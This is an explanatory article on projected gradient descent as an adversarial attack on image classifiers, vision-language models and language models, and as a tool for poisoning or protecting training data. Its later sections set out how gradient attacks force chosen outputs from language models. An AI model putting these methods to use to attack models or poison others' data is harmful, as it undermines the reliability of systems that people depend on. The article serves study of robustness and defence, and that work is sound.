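# Projected gradient descent as an adversarial attack and as a tool for poisoning or protecting training data

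## Background on attacks against trained models and against training data

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is an iterative method for optimising a quantity within an allowed region. It takes a step along a gradient, moves the result back to the nearest allowed point if it falls outside the region, and repeats. In machine-learning security, researchers apply it to a neural network's inputs, most often images, to find changes that are too small for a person to notice but cause the network to give a wrong output. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the usual definition of an adversarial example as a natural-looking input, made by a small and carefully chosen perturbation of a real one, that causes a wrong output. PGD can also alter the images in a training set so that models later trained on them make errors. People can use this to sabotage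 a model or to stop others from training on their photographs.

### Classifiers, loss and two kinds of gradient

A classifier maps an input to one of a fixed set of classes. For an image, the input x is a list of pixel values and the output is a label such as "panda". A neural network computes the label through a series of layers, each of which takes weighted sums of its inputs and then applies a simple non-linear function. Training sets the weights, written θ, which determine what the network does.

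The last layer produces one number per class, called a logit. Logits can take any value, so the softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and horse become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the network predicts "cat". The usual measure of error, cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true class. In this example, the loss is 0.41 if the picture shows a cat and 1.41 if it shows a dog.

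Training lowers this loss by adjusting the weights θ while the pictures stay fixed. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to θ, which measures how the loss would respond to a slight change in each weight, and moves the weights against that gradient. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture to raise the loss. This requires the gradient with respect to the input x, which has one entry for every pixel value. A positive entry means that slightly brightening that pixel would raise the loss. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) traces how back-propagation, which applies the chain rule from the output layer backwards, yields both gradients. Anyone who can train a network can therefore also compute the gradient needed to attack it.

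Most of the experiments use three sets of labelled images. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, with 784 pixels each. CIFAR-10 contains colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, 50,000 of them for training. ImageNet is much larger. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, count 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 classes for the version in common use. Random guessing scores about 10% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet, so an accuracy of a few per cent under attack is worse than chance on the first two but better than chance on ImageNet.

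### Measuring a small change

Judging whether a change is small requires a norm, a function that assigns a size to a list of numbers. Suppose an image has three grey pixels with values 100, 150 and 200, on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). One attacker changes all three, to 108, 142 and 208, and another changes only the first, to 112.

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. It is 8 for the attacker who changed all three pixels and 12 for the one who changed a single pixel. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It is √(8² + 8² + 8²), or about 13.9, for the first attacker and 12 for the second. The two norms rank the images in opposite order, so a limit of 8 in ℓ∞ allows only the first attacker's change, while a limit of 13 in ℓ2 allows only the second's.

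The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change an experiment allows. The inputs within ε of the original form a ball around it. Under ℓ∞, this ball is a box, because each value can change by up to ε regardless of how much the others change.

*Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) describes an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 as standard practice on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The fraction comes from rescaling pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1. The red, green and blue values of every pixel may each rise or fall by at most 8 steps out of 255, or about 3% of the full range. For example, a value of 128 can end anywhere between 120 and 136. A value of 3 can fall only to 0, since the result must be a valid image. The budget does not limit how many pixels change, and an attacker normally changes nearly all of them.

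*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered an explanation of how shifting pixel values by 3% of their range can overturn a confident prediction. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n input values, and the weights have average magnitude m. An attacker who shifts every value by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the score by εmn. The ℓ∞ size of the change is ε however large the image is, but the effect on the score grows with n. With ε = 8/255 and m = 0.1, the score of a three-pixel image rises by less than 0.01, while the score of a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, rises by 9.6. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its pushes up and down mostly cancel. A deep network is not a single weighted sum, so the argument holds only to the extent that the network behaves like one near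 the image. Goodfellow and colleagues supported this assumption by showing that perturbations computed from it fooled the networks they tried.

Pixel norms only roughly measure how visible a change is to people. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel produces a large ℓ2 distance although nobody would notice, whereas faint noise on a smooth, even surface can fit a small budget and still be visible. Serban and colleagues object that real attackers seldom need their changes to be invisible. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or take it down. Researchers still use fixed budgets largely because they allow one attack or defence to be compared with another. A result at 8/255 describes performance at that budget, and claiming real-world security from it requires further argument.

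### Attacking the model or attacking its data

The budget is one part of a threat model, a statement of what an attacker may change, by how much, and with what knowledge. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, describe attackers by their goal, knowledge and capability. Evasion and poisoning differ in the attacker's capability.

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the inputs to a trained model without changing its weights or training data. Researchers measure the attack's success by perturbing a set of test inputs and calculating the fraction that the model still classifies correctly. This fraction is the robust accuracy for the stated attack and perturbation budget. It is an upper bound on the model's true robustness, because a better attack might lower it.

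In data poisoning, the attacker changes the training data before the victim trains a model on them, and does not alter the inputs the model later receives. The attacker therefore influences predictions only indirectly, through the effect of the altered data on training. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) gives this as a reason why poisoning is harder to study and carry out than evasion, since an evasion attack depends only on the learned parameters, while a poisoning attack depends on the entire training set.

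The measure of a poisoning attack's success depends on the attack's goal. Availability poisoning aims to lower accuracy in general, so it is judged by the victim model's accuracy on clean test data. Targeted poisoning aims to change one or a few chosen predictions while keeping overall accuracy high, so that the model passes ordinary checks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, also lists backdoor attacks, in which the attacker plants a trigger pattern in the training data and later adds it to test inputs. A backdoor attack requires control at both stages, unlike plain evasion or plain poisoning.

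Poisoners also differ in whether they can change labels. Relabelling frogs as trucks is a crude way to damage a classifier, and someone who looks through the data may notice. A clean-label attack leaves the labels correct and alters only the pictures. If no pixel value changes by more than 8/255 of its range, a person checking the dataset still sees frogs labelled "frog". PGD suits this kind of poisoning well because it searches for damaging changes within a small limit.

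### What the attacker knows

Computing an input gradient requires access to the model. An attacker with white-box access knows the model's architecture, weights, training data and any defences. Few attackers outside a company have this access. Vassilev and colleagues explain that the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can at best send queries and read the answers. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, and may know the architecture but not the weights.

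An attacker without the weights can still use gradients by training a surrogate model on similar data, making perturbations against it, and trying them on the real target. Perturbations that also work on the target are said to transfer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported this surprising effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. On MNIST, they made adversarial examples for a network with two hidden layers of 200 units and fed them to one with two hidden layers of 100 units. The smaller network misclassified 20.3% of them, while random noise of greater average size caused it no errors. The larger network misclassified only 6.6% of the examples made for the smaller one. Because transfer can be weak and differ by direction, a failed transfer is little evidence that the target is robust.

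Demontis and colleagues later studied what makes an attack transfer from a surrogate model to its target, using several kinds of classifier on handwritten digits, faces and Android malware. Attacks transferred better when the target's loss was sensitive to small input changes and when the gradients of the surrogate and target pointed in similar directions. Simpler surrogates often worked better than complex ones, because their loss varies more smoothly and the attack is less likely to depend on a peculiarity of one model. A stronger attack on the surrogate does not guarantee better transfer. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found that multi-step attacks on ImageNet transferred somewhat less well than single-step attacks.

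For an evasion attacker, a surrogate model is a second-best option. A poisoner usually has to use one, because the victim's model does not exist yet when the poisoner chooses the perturbations. In the threat model of Fowl and colleagues, the poisoner does not know the victim's architecture, training routine, or random starting weights. A poison's success therefore depends almost entirely on whether perturbations made on one network also harm another network trained on the poisoned data.

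### How the two lines of work came together

People were deliberately fooling classifiers before deep networks became popular. Serban and colleagues recount that in 2004 Dalvi and others, followed by Lowd and Meek, got spam past linear filters by altering the text of the e-mail. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes people could hardly see would fool deep image classifiers that performed very well on ordinary test images. They searched for the smallest ℓ2 change that would move an image into a chosen wrong class, and found one for every network and sample they studied. Biggio and others independently developed gradient-based evasion in the same year.

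The search required a lot of computation. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single step of size ε along the sign of the input gradient, which takes only one backward pass. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25 on the 0–1 scale, this made a maxout network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits. That budget is about eight times 8/255, but MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and people can still read the digits.

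Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeated the one-step attack in small increments, clipping every pixel back into its permitted range after each one. They also printed adversarial images from both methods and photographed the prints with a phone. A large fraction of the photographed images still fooled the classifier.

This iterated attack became known as PGD through *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). The paper's threat model fixes a set S of allowed perturbations, and an attack is any method that tries to maximise the loss over S. Goodfellow's step is one quick attempt at this maximisation, and Kurakin's loop is essentially projected gradient descent, long a standard tool for optimisation under constraints. The method is called "descent" because it increases the loss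 by descending on its negative. Mądry and colleagues used the same formula for defence, choosing the weights that minimise this worst-case loss. They did this in practice through adversarial training, in which the trainer keeps recomputing perturbed inputs against the current model and trains on them.

The earliest poisoning attacks that Vassilev and colleagues list targeted a system that generated signatures for computer worms, in 2006, and a spam filter, in 2008. Later work turned to support vector machines and other models simple enough for the attacker to work out how training would respond. In 2018, Demontis and colleagues wrote evasion and poisoning as one projected gradient-ascent algorithm, but their version of poisoning still had to track how the trained model changed as the poison changed. Fowl and colleagues, who in 2021 still described the literature as "largely partitioned" into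 evasion and poisoning, dropped that requirement. They ran PGD against an ordinary trained network, as an evasion attacker would, and used the resulting adversarial examples as training data.

Fowl and colleagues also considered an unusual poisoner, a social media company that could imperceptibly alter its users' pictures before publishing them so that anyone who scraped the site would end up with a poor model. A saboteur and such a company can use the same perturbation, computed with the same objective and budget, and the literature calls the person who trains on it the "victim" in both cases, even if that person took the pictures without permission. The two differ mostly in how much of the data they control. A saboteur who slips pictures into somebody else's collection may reach only a small part of it. A company can treat every picture it publishes, so Fowl and colleagues perturbed the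 whole training set in their main experiments. Even the company does not control all the training data, since a scraper may hold clean pictures from another site, or from the same site before the protection began.

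## How to run projected gradient descent

An attacker running PGD against a classifier looks for the perturbation δ in the allowed set S that maximizes the loss L(θ, x + δ, y), where θ are the weights, x is the clean image and y is its true label. The loss of a deep network rises and falls irregularly over S, and no formula gives its maximum, so the attacker starts at a point in S and tries to increase the loss in small steps.

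The method is called "descent" because increasing L is the same as decreasing −L. Getting this sign wrong will produce images that the network classifies more confidently than the originals.

### The loop

One run of the attack goes as follows.

1. Choose a starting perturbation, usually by drawing each entry of δ at random between −ε and ε.
2. Feed the current image x + δ through the network to get the loss, then back-propagate to get the gradient of the loss with respect to the image.
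3. Move the image by an amount α, the step size, in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
4. Project. If the total change from the clean image now exceeds the budget, replace it with the nearest change that does not.
5. Clip any pixel value that has left the valid range.
6. If the loss at the new image is the highest so far, save the image. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps, then return the saved image.

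For an ℓ∞ budget, Mądry and colleagues write the gradient, step and projection as one update:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, ∇ₓL is the input gradient, and Π is the projection. The projection measures the change from the clean image, not from the previous step's image. Otherwise the allowed region would move at every step, and forty steps of 0.01 could shift a pixel by 0.4 under a limit of 0.3.

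Kurakin and colleagues started from the clean image, while Mądry and colleagues started from a random point within the budget. Random starts let an attacker repeat the run from several points and keep the best result. They also keep the attack from getting stuck at the clean image under some objectives. For example, an attacker might try to maximize the squared distance between the network's internal representation of the image and the original representation. At the clean image this distance is at its minimum of zero, so the gradient is also zero and the attack never moves. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), which attacks models through the part that processes images, adds a little Gaussian noise to the image before starting.

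Saving the best image matters because a gradient describes the loss only near the current image, so a step can overshoot and lower the loss. Someone who only wants to measure robust accuracy can stop at the first image that the network misclassifies, though the loop is not guaranteed to find one. Kurakin and colleagues call all of their outputs "adversarial images" whether or not the network misclassifies them, so the term does not imply that the attack succeeded.

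### The direction of a step

Close to the current image, the loss is approximately linear. If g is the gradient and v is a small step, then L(x + v) ≈ L(x) + g·v, where g·v is the sum of the products gᵢvᵢ. The best step of a given size makes g·v as large as possible. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) state this general rule in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*. The best step depends on the norm used to measure its size.

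Under ℓ∞, the attacker can maximise each product gᵢvᵢ separately by setting vᵢ to α when gᵢ is positive and to −α when it is negative. The best step is therefore α · sign(g). A pixel with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient, because the limit α applies to each pixel separately.

Under ℓ2, the constraint limits the length of the whole step v to α, instead of limiting each entry separately. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, g·v is at most the length of g times the length of v, with equality only when v points in the same direction as g. The best step is therefore α · g/‖g‖₂, the gradient rescaled to length α. With g = (3, −4) and α = 0.1, the ℓ∞ step is (0.1, −0.1) and the ℓ2 step is (0.06, −0.08). Neither rule depends on the overall size of the gradient, so the steps don't shrink even when the network is confident and the gradient is very small.

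Goodfellow and colleagues called their one-step attack, a sign step with α = ε, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It is exact for logistic regression, which classifies inputs using one weighted sum, because the gradient's signs are the same everywhere. They trained a logistic regression model to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

In a deep network, the gradient changes as the input changes. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues, 2025), which used PGD to compare two designs of image model, assumes that linear effects dominate at budgets up to 8/255. The CIFAR-10 results of Mądry and colleagues suggest that the linear approximation can be rough even at 8/255. At that budget, their adversarially trained network kept 56.1% accuracy under FGSM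 but only 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. If the loss had been linear across the allowed set, both attacks would have found the same images. On MNIST, *Evasion Attacks* (2026) likewise found that PGD consistently did more damage than FGSM under the same limits.

### Projecting back into the budget

Projecting onto an ℓ∞ ball clips each entry of δ to the range [−ε, ε]. Wong (2022) implements this in *Adversarial* with a single clamping operation. To project onto an ℓ2 ball, the attacker multiplies every entry by ε/‖δ‖₂ if the perturbation's length, ‖δ‖₂, exceeds ε. For example, the perturbation (0.6, 0.8) has length 1, so projecting it onto an ℓ2 ball with ε = 0.5 gives (0.3, 0.4). This preserves the perturbation's direction, whereas projecting onto an ℓ∞ ball with the same ε changes it by giving (0.5, 0.5).

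The valid pixel range is a second constraint, and under ℓ∞ the two combine into one range per pixel. With a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, a pixel of value 250 may end anywhere from 242 to 255. Kurakin and colleagues apply both limits in one formula. They also use whole numbers with steps of 1, so an ordinary image file can store every intermediate picture. PGD code that uses fractions has to round the result when saving it to such a file.

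Under ℓ2, the attacker can shrink the perturbation first and then clip the pixels to the valid range. Clipping moves a pixel value closer to its original value, so it cannot make the perturbation exceed the ℓ2 budget. The result always satisfies both constraints, though it is not always the nearest point that does.

### A run by hand

Suppose an image has two pixels, which we change by a and b, and the loss is a + b − 5b². Each change may be at most 0.3 in either direction, the step size is 0.1, and the run starts from zero to keep the arithmetic simple. Raising a always raises the loss. Raising b raises the loss until b = 0.1 and lowers it after that.

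The gradient is (1, 1 − 10b), which at the start equals (1, 1). FGSM therefore moves both pixels up by the full 0.3 and lands on (0.3, 0.3). The loss there is 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.45 = 0.15. PGD computes the gradient again after every step:

| Step | Changes (a, b) | Loss | Gradient at this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | (1, 1) |
| 1 | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.15 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.25 | (1, 0) |
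| 3 | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.35 | (1, 0) |
| 4 | (0.4, 0.1), clipped to (0.3, 0.1) | 0.35 | (1, 0) |

After one step, PGD reaches the same loss that FGSM reached with three times the change. At b = 0.1 the second entry of the gradient is zero, so b stays there while a rises to its upper limit. The final loss of 0.35 is the maximum over the allowed set, since a is as large as allowed and b is at the value that maximizes the loss.

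The step size happens to suit this starting point. If the run starts at (0, 0.04) instead, b alternates between 0.04 and 0.14, passing over the best value each time. Once a reaches 0.3, the loss alternates between 0.342 and 0.332. An attacker who returns the last image then gets 0.332 after any even number of steps, while one who saves the best image always has 0.342. Smaller steps would come closer to 0.35, and automatic versions of PGD shorten the step when progress stalls.

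### Targeted attacks

An untargeted attack succeeds if the network predicts any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a label t and tries to make the network predict it. The attacker computes the loss on t instead of the true label and minimizes it, so the plus sign in the update becomes a minus. The projection and clipping stay the same.

Kurakin and colleagues introduced their targeted version because untargeted errors on ImageNet can be uninteresting. Many of the 1,000 classes are similar, so an attack may only make the network mistake one breed of sled dog for another. They targeted the class that the network considered least likely for the clean image, so that it might mistake a dog for an aeroplane. They tested the attacks on Inception v3 with all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. FGSM halved accuracy even at the smallest budget, 2 on the 0–255 scale, but accuracy fell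 little further until the budget passed 32. The targeted attack made the network misclassify most images at relatively small budgets.

A targeted attack, which aims at one chosen wrong class, can cause more errors than an untargeted attack, which only moves the input away from the true class. If any misclassification counts as a success, a targeted attack can succeed without reaching its target. In the MNIST tests of Mądry and colleagues, an adversarially trained network had 92.7% accuracy under a 40-step targeted attack and 93.2% under an untargeted attack of the same length. The difference is small, but it means the untargeted attack had not found every error within the perturbation budget.

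### One perturbation for many images

A universal perturbation is a single δ that has to work on many images, including ones the attacker has never seen. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, consider such perturbations a realistic threat to systems with cameras. They cite an attack in which a semi-transparent sticker on the camera added the same pattern to every picture, so the attacker did not need to know each scene in advance.

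To compute such a pattern, the attacker replaces the loss on one image with the average loss over a sample of images that all carry the same δ, then runs PGD as before. The sample usually has to be large for the pattern to work on unseen images, but each step can use a random subset of it. The best universal perturbation can never produce a higher average loss than the best individual perturbations, because an attacker who can perturb each image separately could still apply the universal pattern to all of them.

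A perturbation shared by all the images in the sample can reach a high average loss by raising the loss of only a few, because cross-entropy has no upper limit. Suppose one δ raises the loss of image A to 10 and leaves image B at 0.1, still correctly classified. Another δ makes the network misclassify both, each with a loss of 2. The first has the higher average, 5.05 against 2, although it causes only one error. Mummadi and colleagues therefore cap the loss of each image at −log 0.2, about 1.61, which is the loss when the true class has a probability of 0.2. With the cap, the averages become about 0.86 and 1.61, so maximizing the average with PGD now favors the perturbation that causes two errors.

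### What a run costs

Each step of PGD needs one forward pass through the network for the loss and one backward pass for the gradient. The sign, projection and clipping take almost no compute by comparison. FGSM needs one forward-backward pair per image. PGD with K steps and R random starts needs K × R pairs, plus one forward pass at the end of each start to check the last image. The loss used to decide which image to save needs no extra pass, because the next step's forward pass already computes it.

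The strongest MNIST test by Mądry and colleagues ran 100 steps from each of 20 starts, which takes 2,000 pairs of forward and backward passes per image. The full MNIST test set of 10,000 images therefore requires 20 million pairs, compared with 10,000 for FGSM. The attacker can process images in large batches because the attack on each image is independent of the others. A universal attack must run a pair of passes at each step for every image in its current sample.

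### Images shown to vision-language models

A vision-language model takes a picture and text, such as a question, and replies in text. An encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, which a language model processes together with the text. An attacker can back-propagate through both parts to the pixels, and so can use the same budget, step and projection as for a classifier.

A multimodal language model needs a different loss from a classifier because it outputs a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) rather than a single label. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, add up the negative log-probabilities of the tokens in a reference answer, each computed given the picture, the question and the preceding tokens. If the reference answer is "red bus", and the model gives "red" a probability of 0.5 and then "bus"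 a probability of 0.8, the loss is −ln 0.5 − ln 0.8, or about 0.92. An untargeted attack raises this sum for a correct answer, while a targeted attack lowers it for a sentence the attacker chooses.

People can word a correct answer in several ways, so a picture that makes "red bus" unlikely may still let the model answer "a bus". Malik and colleagues ran two attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model, using 500 pictures and questions from the VQAv2 dataset. The first attack used 100 steps of a PGD variant with automatic step sizes to raise the loss on one reference answer. At a budget of 8/255, accuracy fell from 75.46% to 26.34%. The second attack used several reference answers, then attacked the examples the model still answered correctly again at higher numerical precision, and accuracy fell to zero. The first attack alone would therefore have overstated the model's robustness.

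Forcing a particular caption takes far more steps. Malik and colleagues ran 75 attacks, pairing each of 25 pictures with three target captions. Each attack took 10,000 steps, for a total of 750,000 pairs of forward and backward passes. Against LLaVA with its standard image encoder, the success rate approached 100%.

In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) reported much less damage to a larger version of the same model. They also used 500 questions from VQAv2, and accuracy fell from 87.4% to 79.0% at a budget of 8/255. Their attack ran for only 5 steps at the smallest budget, rising to 30 at the largest. At 255/255, the model still answered 51.4% of the questions correctly.

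That last figure is hard to accept as a measure of robustness. A budget of 255/255 lets the attacker replace any picture with any other, including a blank one. A blank picture would not bring accuracy to zero, because a model can guess some answers from the question alone, but a search for the worst picture should lower accuracy at least as much as a blank one would. The other model in the study, Llama 3.2 Vision, scored 33.0% at 8/255 and 37.4% at 128/255, although the larger budget includes every picture the smaller one allows. With 500 questions, chance may explain part of that rise.

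Llama's accuracy fell by fewer percentage points, which Fox and colleagues tentatively suggest is because its design made it more robust, but their data do not support this well. The attack appears to have stopped far short of the worst case on both models, and Llama's accuracy on clean pictures was only 42.8%, compared with the 75.2% reported by its developer, Meta. They attribute most of that gap to details of their set-up, such as how they formatted the questions.

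### Text

PGD requires small steps in any direction, which some allowed sets do not permit. Wong's examples include patches, where the attacker may repaint a small region of an image however they like, and replacing words with synonyms. Gradient steps can choose a patch's colours, but its position has to be chosen another way, such as by random search. In text, every replacement has this problem because there is nothing halfway between two words.

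A tester can avoid the problem by trying a prepared list of edits. *Evasion Attacks* did this with text messages and a spam classifier, and in the examples it showed, the edits hardly changed the classifier's confidence. This method tests only the listed edits, and a search that maximises the loss might find more damaging ones.

In *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) made text continuous during the attack. A language model represents each token as a list with one entry for every token in its vocabulary, 1 for the token itself and 0 for the rest. The attack also allows any other list of non-negative weights that add up to 1. The set of all such lists is called the probability simplex. With a vocabulary of three tokens, (0, 1, 0) stands for the second token and (0.7, 0.3, 0) for a blend of the first two. The model can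 process a blend as a weighted average of the tokens' vectors, so the loss has a gradient with respect to the weights.

The projection returns the weights to the simplex. No perturbation budget limits how far they may move, so the attacker can completely replace the tokens in the open part of the text. Suppose a gradient step leaves one position with weights (0.9, 0.5, −0.1), which total 1.3. The projection subtracts the same number from every weight and sets any negative result to zero, with the number chosen so that the total is 1. Here it subtracts 0.2, which gives (0.7, 0.3, 0). An algorithm finds the number by sorting the weights, which is quick even for a large vocabulary. The projection often sets weights to exactly zero. In one run on the model Falcon 7B Instruct, the number of tokens with nonzero weight at each position fell from about 65,000 to about 10.

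Other methods stay on the simplex without projecting. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (2025) uses exponentiated gradient descent, which multiplies each weight by an exponential factor that depends on its gradient, then divides all the weights by their sum. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025), which aims to recover a model's input from its output, optimizes unrestricted numbers and converts them to weights with a softmax. In exact arithmetic, both methods keep positive weights above zero, so they do not remove tokens by setting their weights to zero, as the simplex projection does.

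A blend that achieves the attacker's aim may fail once the attacker rounds it to real tokens. To reduce this risk, Geisler and colleagues added a second projection that limits how evenly a position can spread its weight. They measured the spread by the Gini index, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared weights. It equals 0 for a single token and 0.42 for (0.7, 0.3, 0). If the limit is 0.32, the projection moves (0.7, 0.3, 0) away from the even mixture (0.5, 0.5, 0) to (0.8, 0.2, 0), where the index equals the limit. If this move makes a weight negative, the attacker repeats the simplex projection, and the index may miss the limit slightly until later steps correct it.

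After every step, the attack rounds each position to its heaviest token, runs the model on the resulting text, and saves the text if its loss is the lowest so far. The loss here measures how unlikely a chosen output is, so the attack tries to lower it. Saving the best result matters more than it does with images, because the blend's loss can keep falling while the rounded text gets no better. Geisler and colleagues found that many steps could pass without an improvement, and they restarted the search from the best text after a set number of such steps.

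*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reuses both projections with a different objective and describes two further precautions. It limits the length of the gradient at each position to 20, because a sudden spike would distort the average of recent gradients that the Adam optimiser uses. It also converts the rounded tokens into text and back, because the text can split into different tokens.

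Geisler and colleagues compared PGD with GCG, which uses gradients to guide a search among real tokens. On Vicuna 7B, PGD completed 28.2 iterations per second and GCG completed 0.3. But PGD processed 25 texts in parallel, and each GCG iteration does more work, so PGD reached equally strong results at most about ten times faster. GBDA, an earlier gradient attack, had mostly failed despite running at 29.3 iterations per second, so speed does not explain PGD's success. Unlike PGD, GBDA used randomly sampled blends of tokens and had no projection to keep them close to real tokens.

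Geisler and colleagues credit most of the improvement over GBDA to their choice of relaxation. Adding the limit on spread and letting the text grow or shrink during the attack together lowered the average loss from 0.092 to 0.078. The standard errors were 0.014 and 0.009, so the benefit of these two additions is less certain.

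## Why PGD counts as a strong gradient attack

PGD returns the worst image it finds, which may not be the worst in the allowed set. Mądry and colleagues argued in 2017, based on experiments rather than a proof, that the image it finds is usually almost as bad, and that other methods based on input gradients are unlikely to do much better. Their defence depends on this claim, because adversarial training uses PGD to find the perturbations it trains on.

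### The min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues choose the weights θ by solving

min over θ of ρ(θ), where ρ(θ) = E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over the labelled images (x, y) that the network will face. The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training. Problems of this form go back to Abraham Wald's work on statistical decisions in the 1930s and 1940s.

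Suppose one set of weights gives an image a loss of 0.1 when clean and 5 under the worst perturbation, and another set gives 0.4 and 0.9. The first set is better under the ordinary training objective, and the second under the min-max objective.

A cross-entropy loss below ln 2, about 0.69, means that the true class has a probability above one half, so the network predicts it. If the maximum loss over S is below ln 2, no perturbation in S can change the prediction, whatever method the attacker uses. PGD only gives a lower bound on that maximum, so a low loss under PGD does not guarantee that other attacks will fail.

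### The restart experiment

A local maximum is a point from which no small allowed move raises the loss. A deep network's loss can have many local maxima within the perturbation budget. If the loss varied widely among them, a single run of PGD would be weak evidence about the worst case.

Mądry and colleagues took five test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each one until the loss stopped rising, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. For each image and network, the final losses fell in a narrow cluster with no outliers. The losses were much lower on the adversarially trained networks. In a separate set of 20 runs per image, the loss levelled off after a small number of steps.

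The runs ended at different points. Two final perturbations were about as far apart as two random points in the allowed set would be, and the angle between them was close to 90 degrees. Along the straight line from one maximum to another, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. The allowed set therefore seems to contain many separate maxima with similar loss, so it matters little which one a run reaches. Mądry and colleagues compared this to the common belief that a network's training loss, as a function of its weights, has many local minima with very similar values.

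### The first-order conjecture

Based on these results, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input will not find significantly better maxima than PGD. They call such an attacker a first-order adversary, because a gradient consists of first derivatives. If the conjecture holds, a network that withstands PGD should withstand every other first-order attack.

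Mądry and colleagues compared this to cryptography, where a scheme counts as secure if no attacker can break it in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size), even if an attacker with unlimited time might. They limit the attacker's information instead of the running time, on the grounds that people solve the vast majority of optimisation problems in machine learning with first-order methods. The analogy is loose because cryptographers often base a scheme's security on a specific problem that many people have tried and failed to solve quickly, such as factoring large numbers, and the conjecture has no such problem behind it.

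Mądry and colleagues also expected attackers without access to the network's gradients to do worse. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network classified 50.0% of images correctly when seven steps of PGD used its own gradients. Its accuracy was 64.2% when the attack used gradients from an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when it used gradients from an ordinary network of the same design.

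### How well the conjecture holds up

The restart experiment can't rule out higher maxima that PGD rarely reaches from random starts. If one start in a million led to a much higher maximum, 100,000 starts would miss it about 90% of the time. The chance could be far smaller than one in a million, because even a wide region can fill a tiny fraction of a high-dimensional set. On MNIST, a box half as wide as the allowed set in each of the 784 directions fills only 1/2⁷⁸⁴ of it. A different attack could still reach such a region by following a better path. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima might exist and said only that first-order methods seem to have trouble finding them.

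Runs with similar losses can still have different outcomes. On MNIST, accuracy was 93.2% after one 40-step run per image, 90.4% when the attacker kept the best of 20 runs, and 89.3% with 20 runs of 100 steps. An image counts as an error only if the perturbation pushes it across a decision boundary, so a slightly higher loss can change the result for an image near the boundary.

The other attacks in the paper were not a very independent check. One used Carlini and Wagner's loss function, but Mądry and colleagues optimised it with PGD. The rest were FGSM, a targeted attack, and images transferred from other networks.

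Later tests provide better evidence that PGD is a strong attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, evaluates networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two are automatic versions of PGD, and one, Square, uses random search instead of gradients. RobustBench lists the network of Mądry and colleagues at 44.04% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with the 45.8% they measured with 20 steps of PGD. The networks may not be identical, since their clean accuracies also differ slightly (87.14% and 87.3%), but years of work on attacks seem to have lowered the estimate by only about two points.

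Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, reports a similar result for newer adversarially trained networks. Adding the other two attacks to the two PGD variants changed measured accuracy by at most 0.02 points. The conjecture has therefore held up well for networks of this kind. It applies much less to plain PGD with a badly chosen loss or step size, which better-tuned gradient attacks can beat, or to networks with gradient masking, where harmful perturbations exist but the gradients do not lead to them.

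### What theory proves

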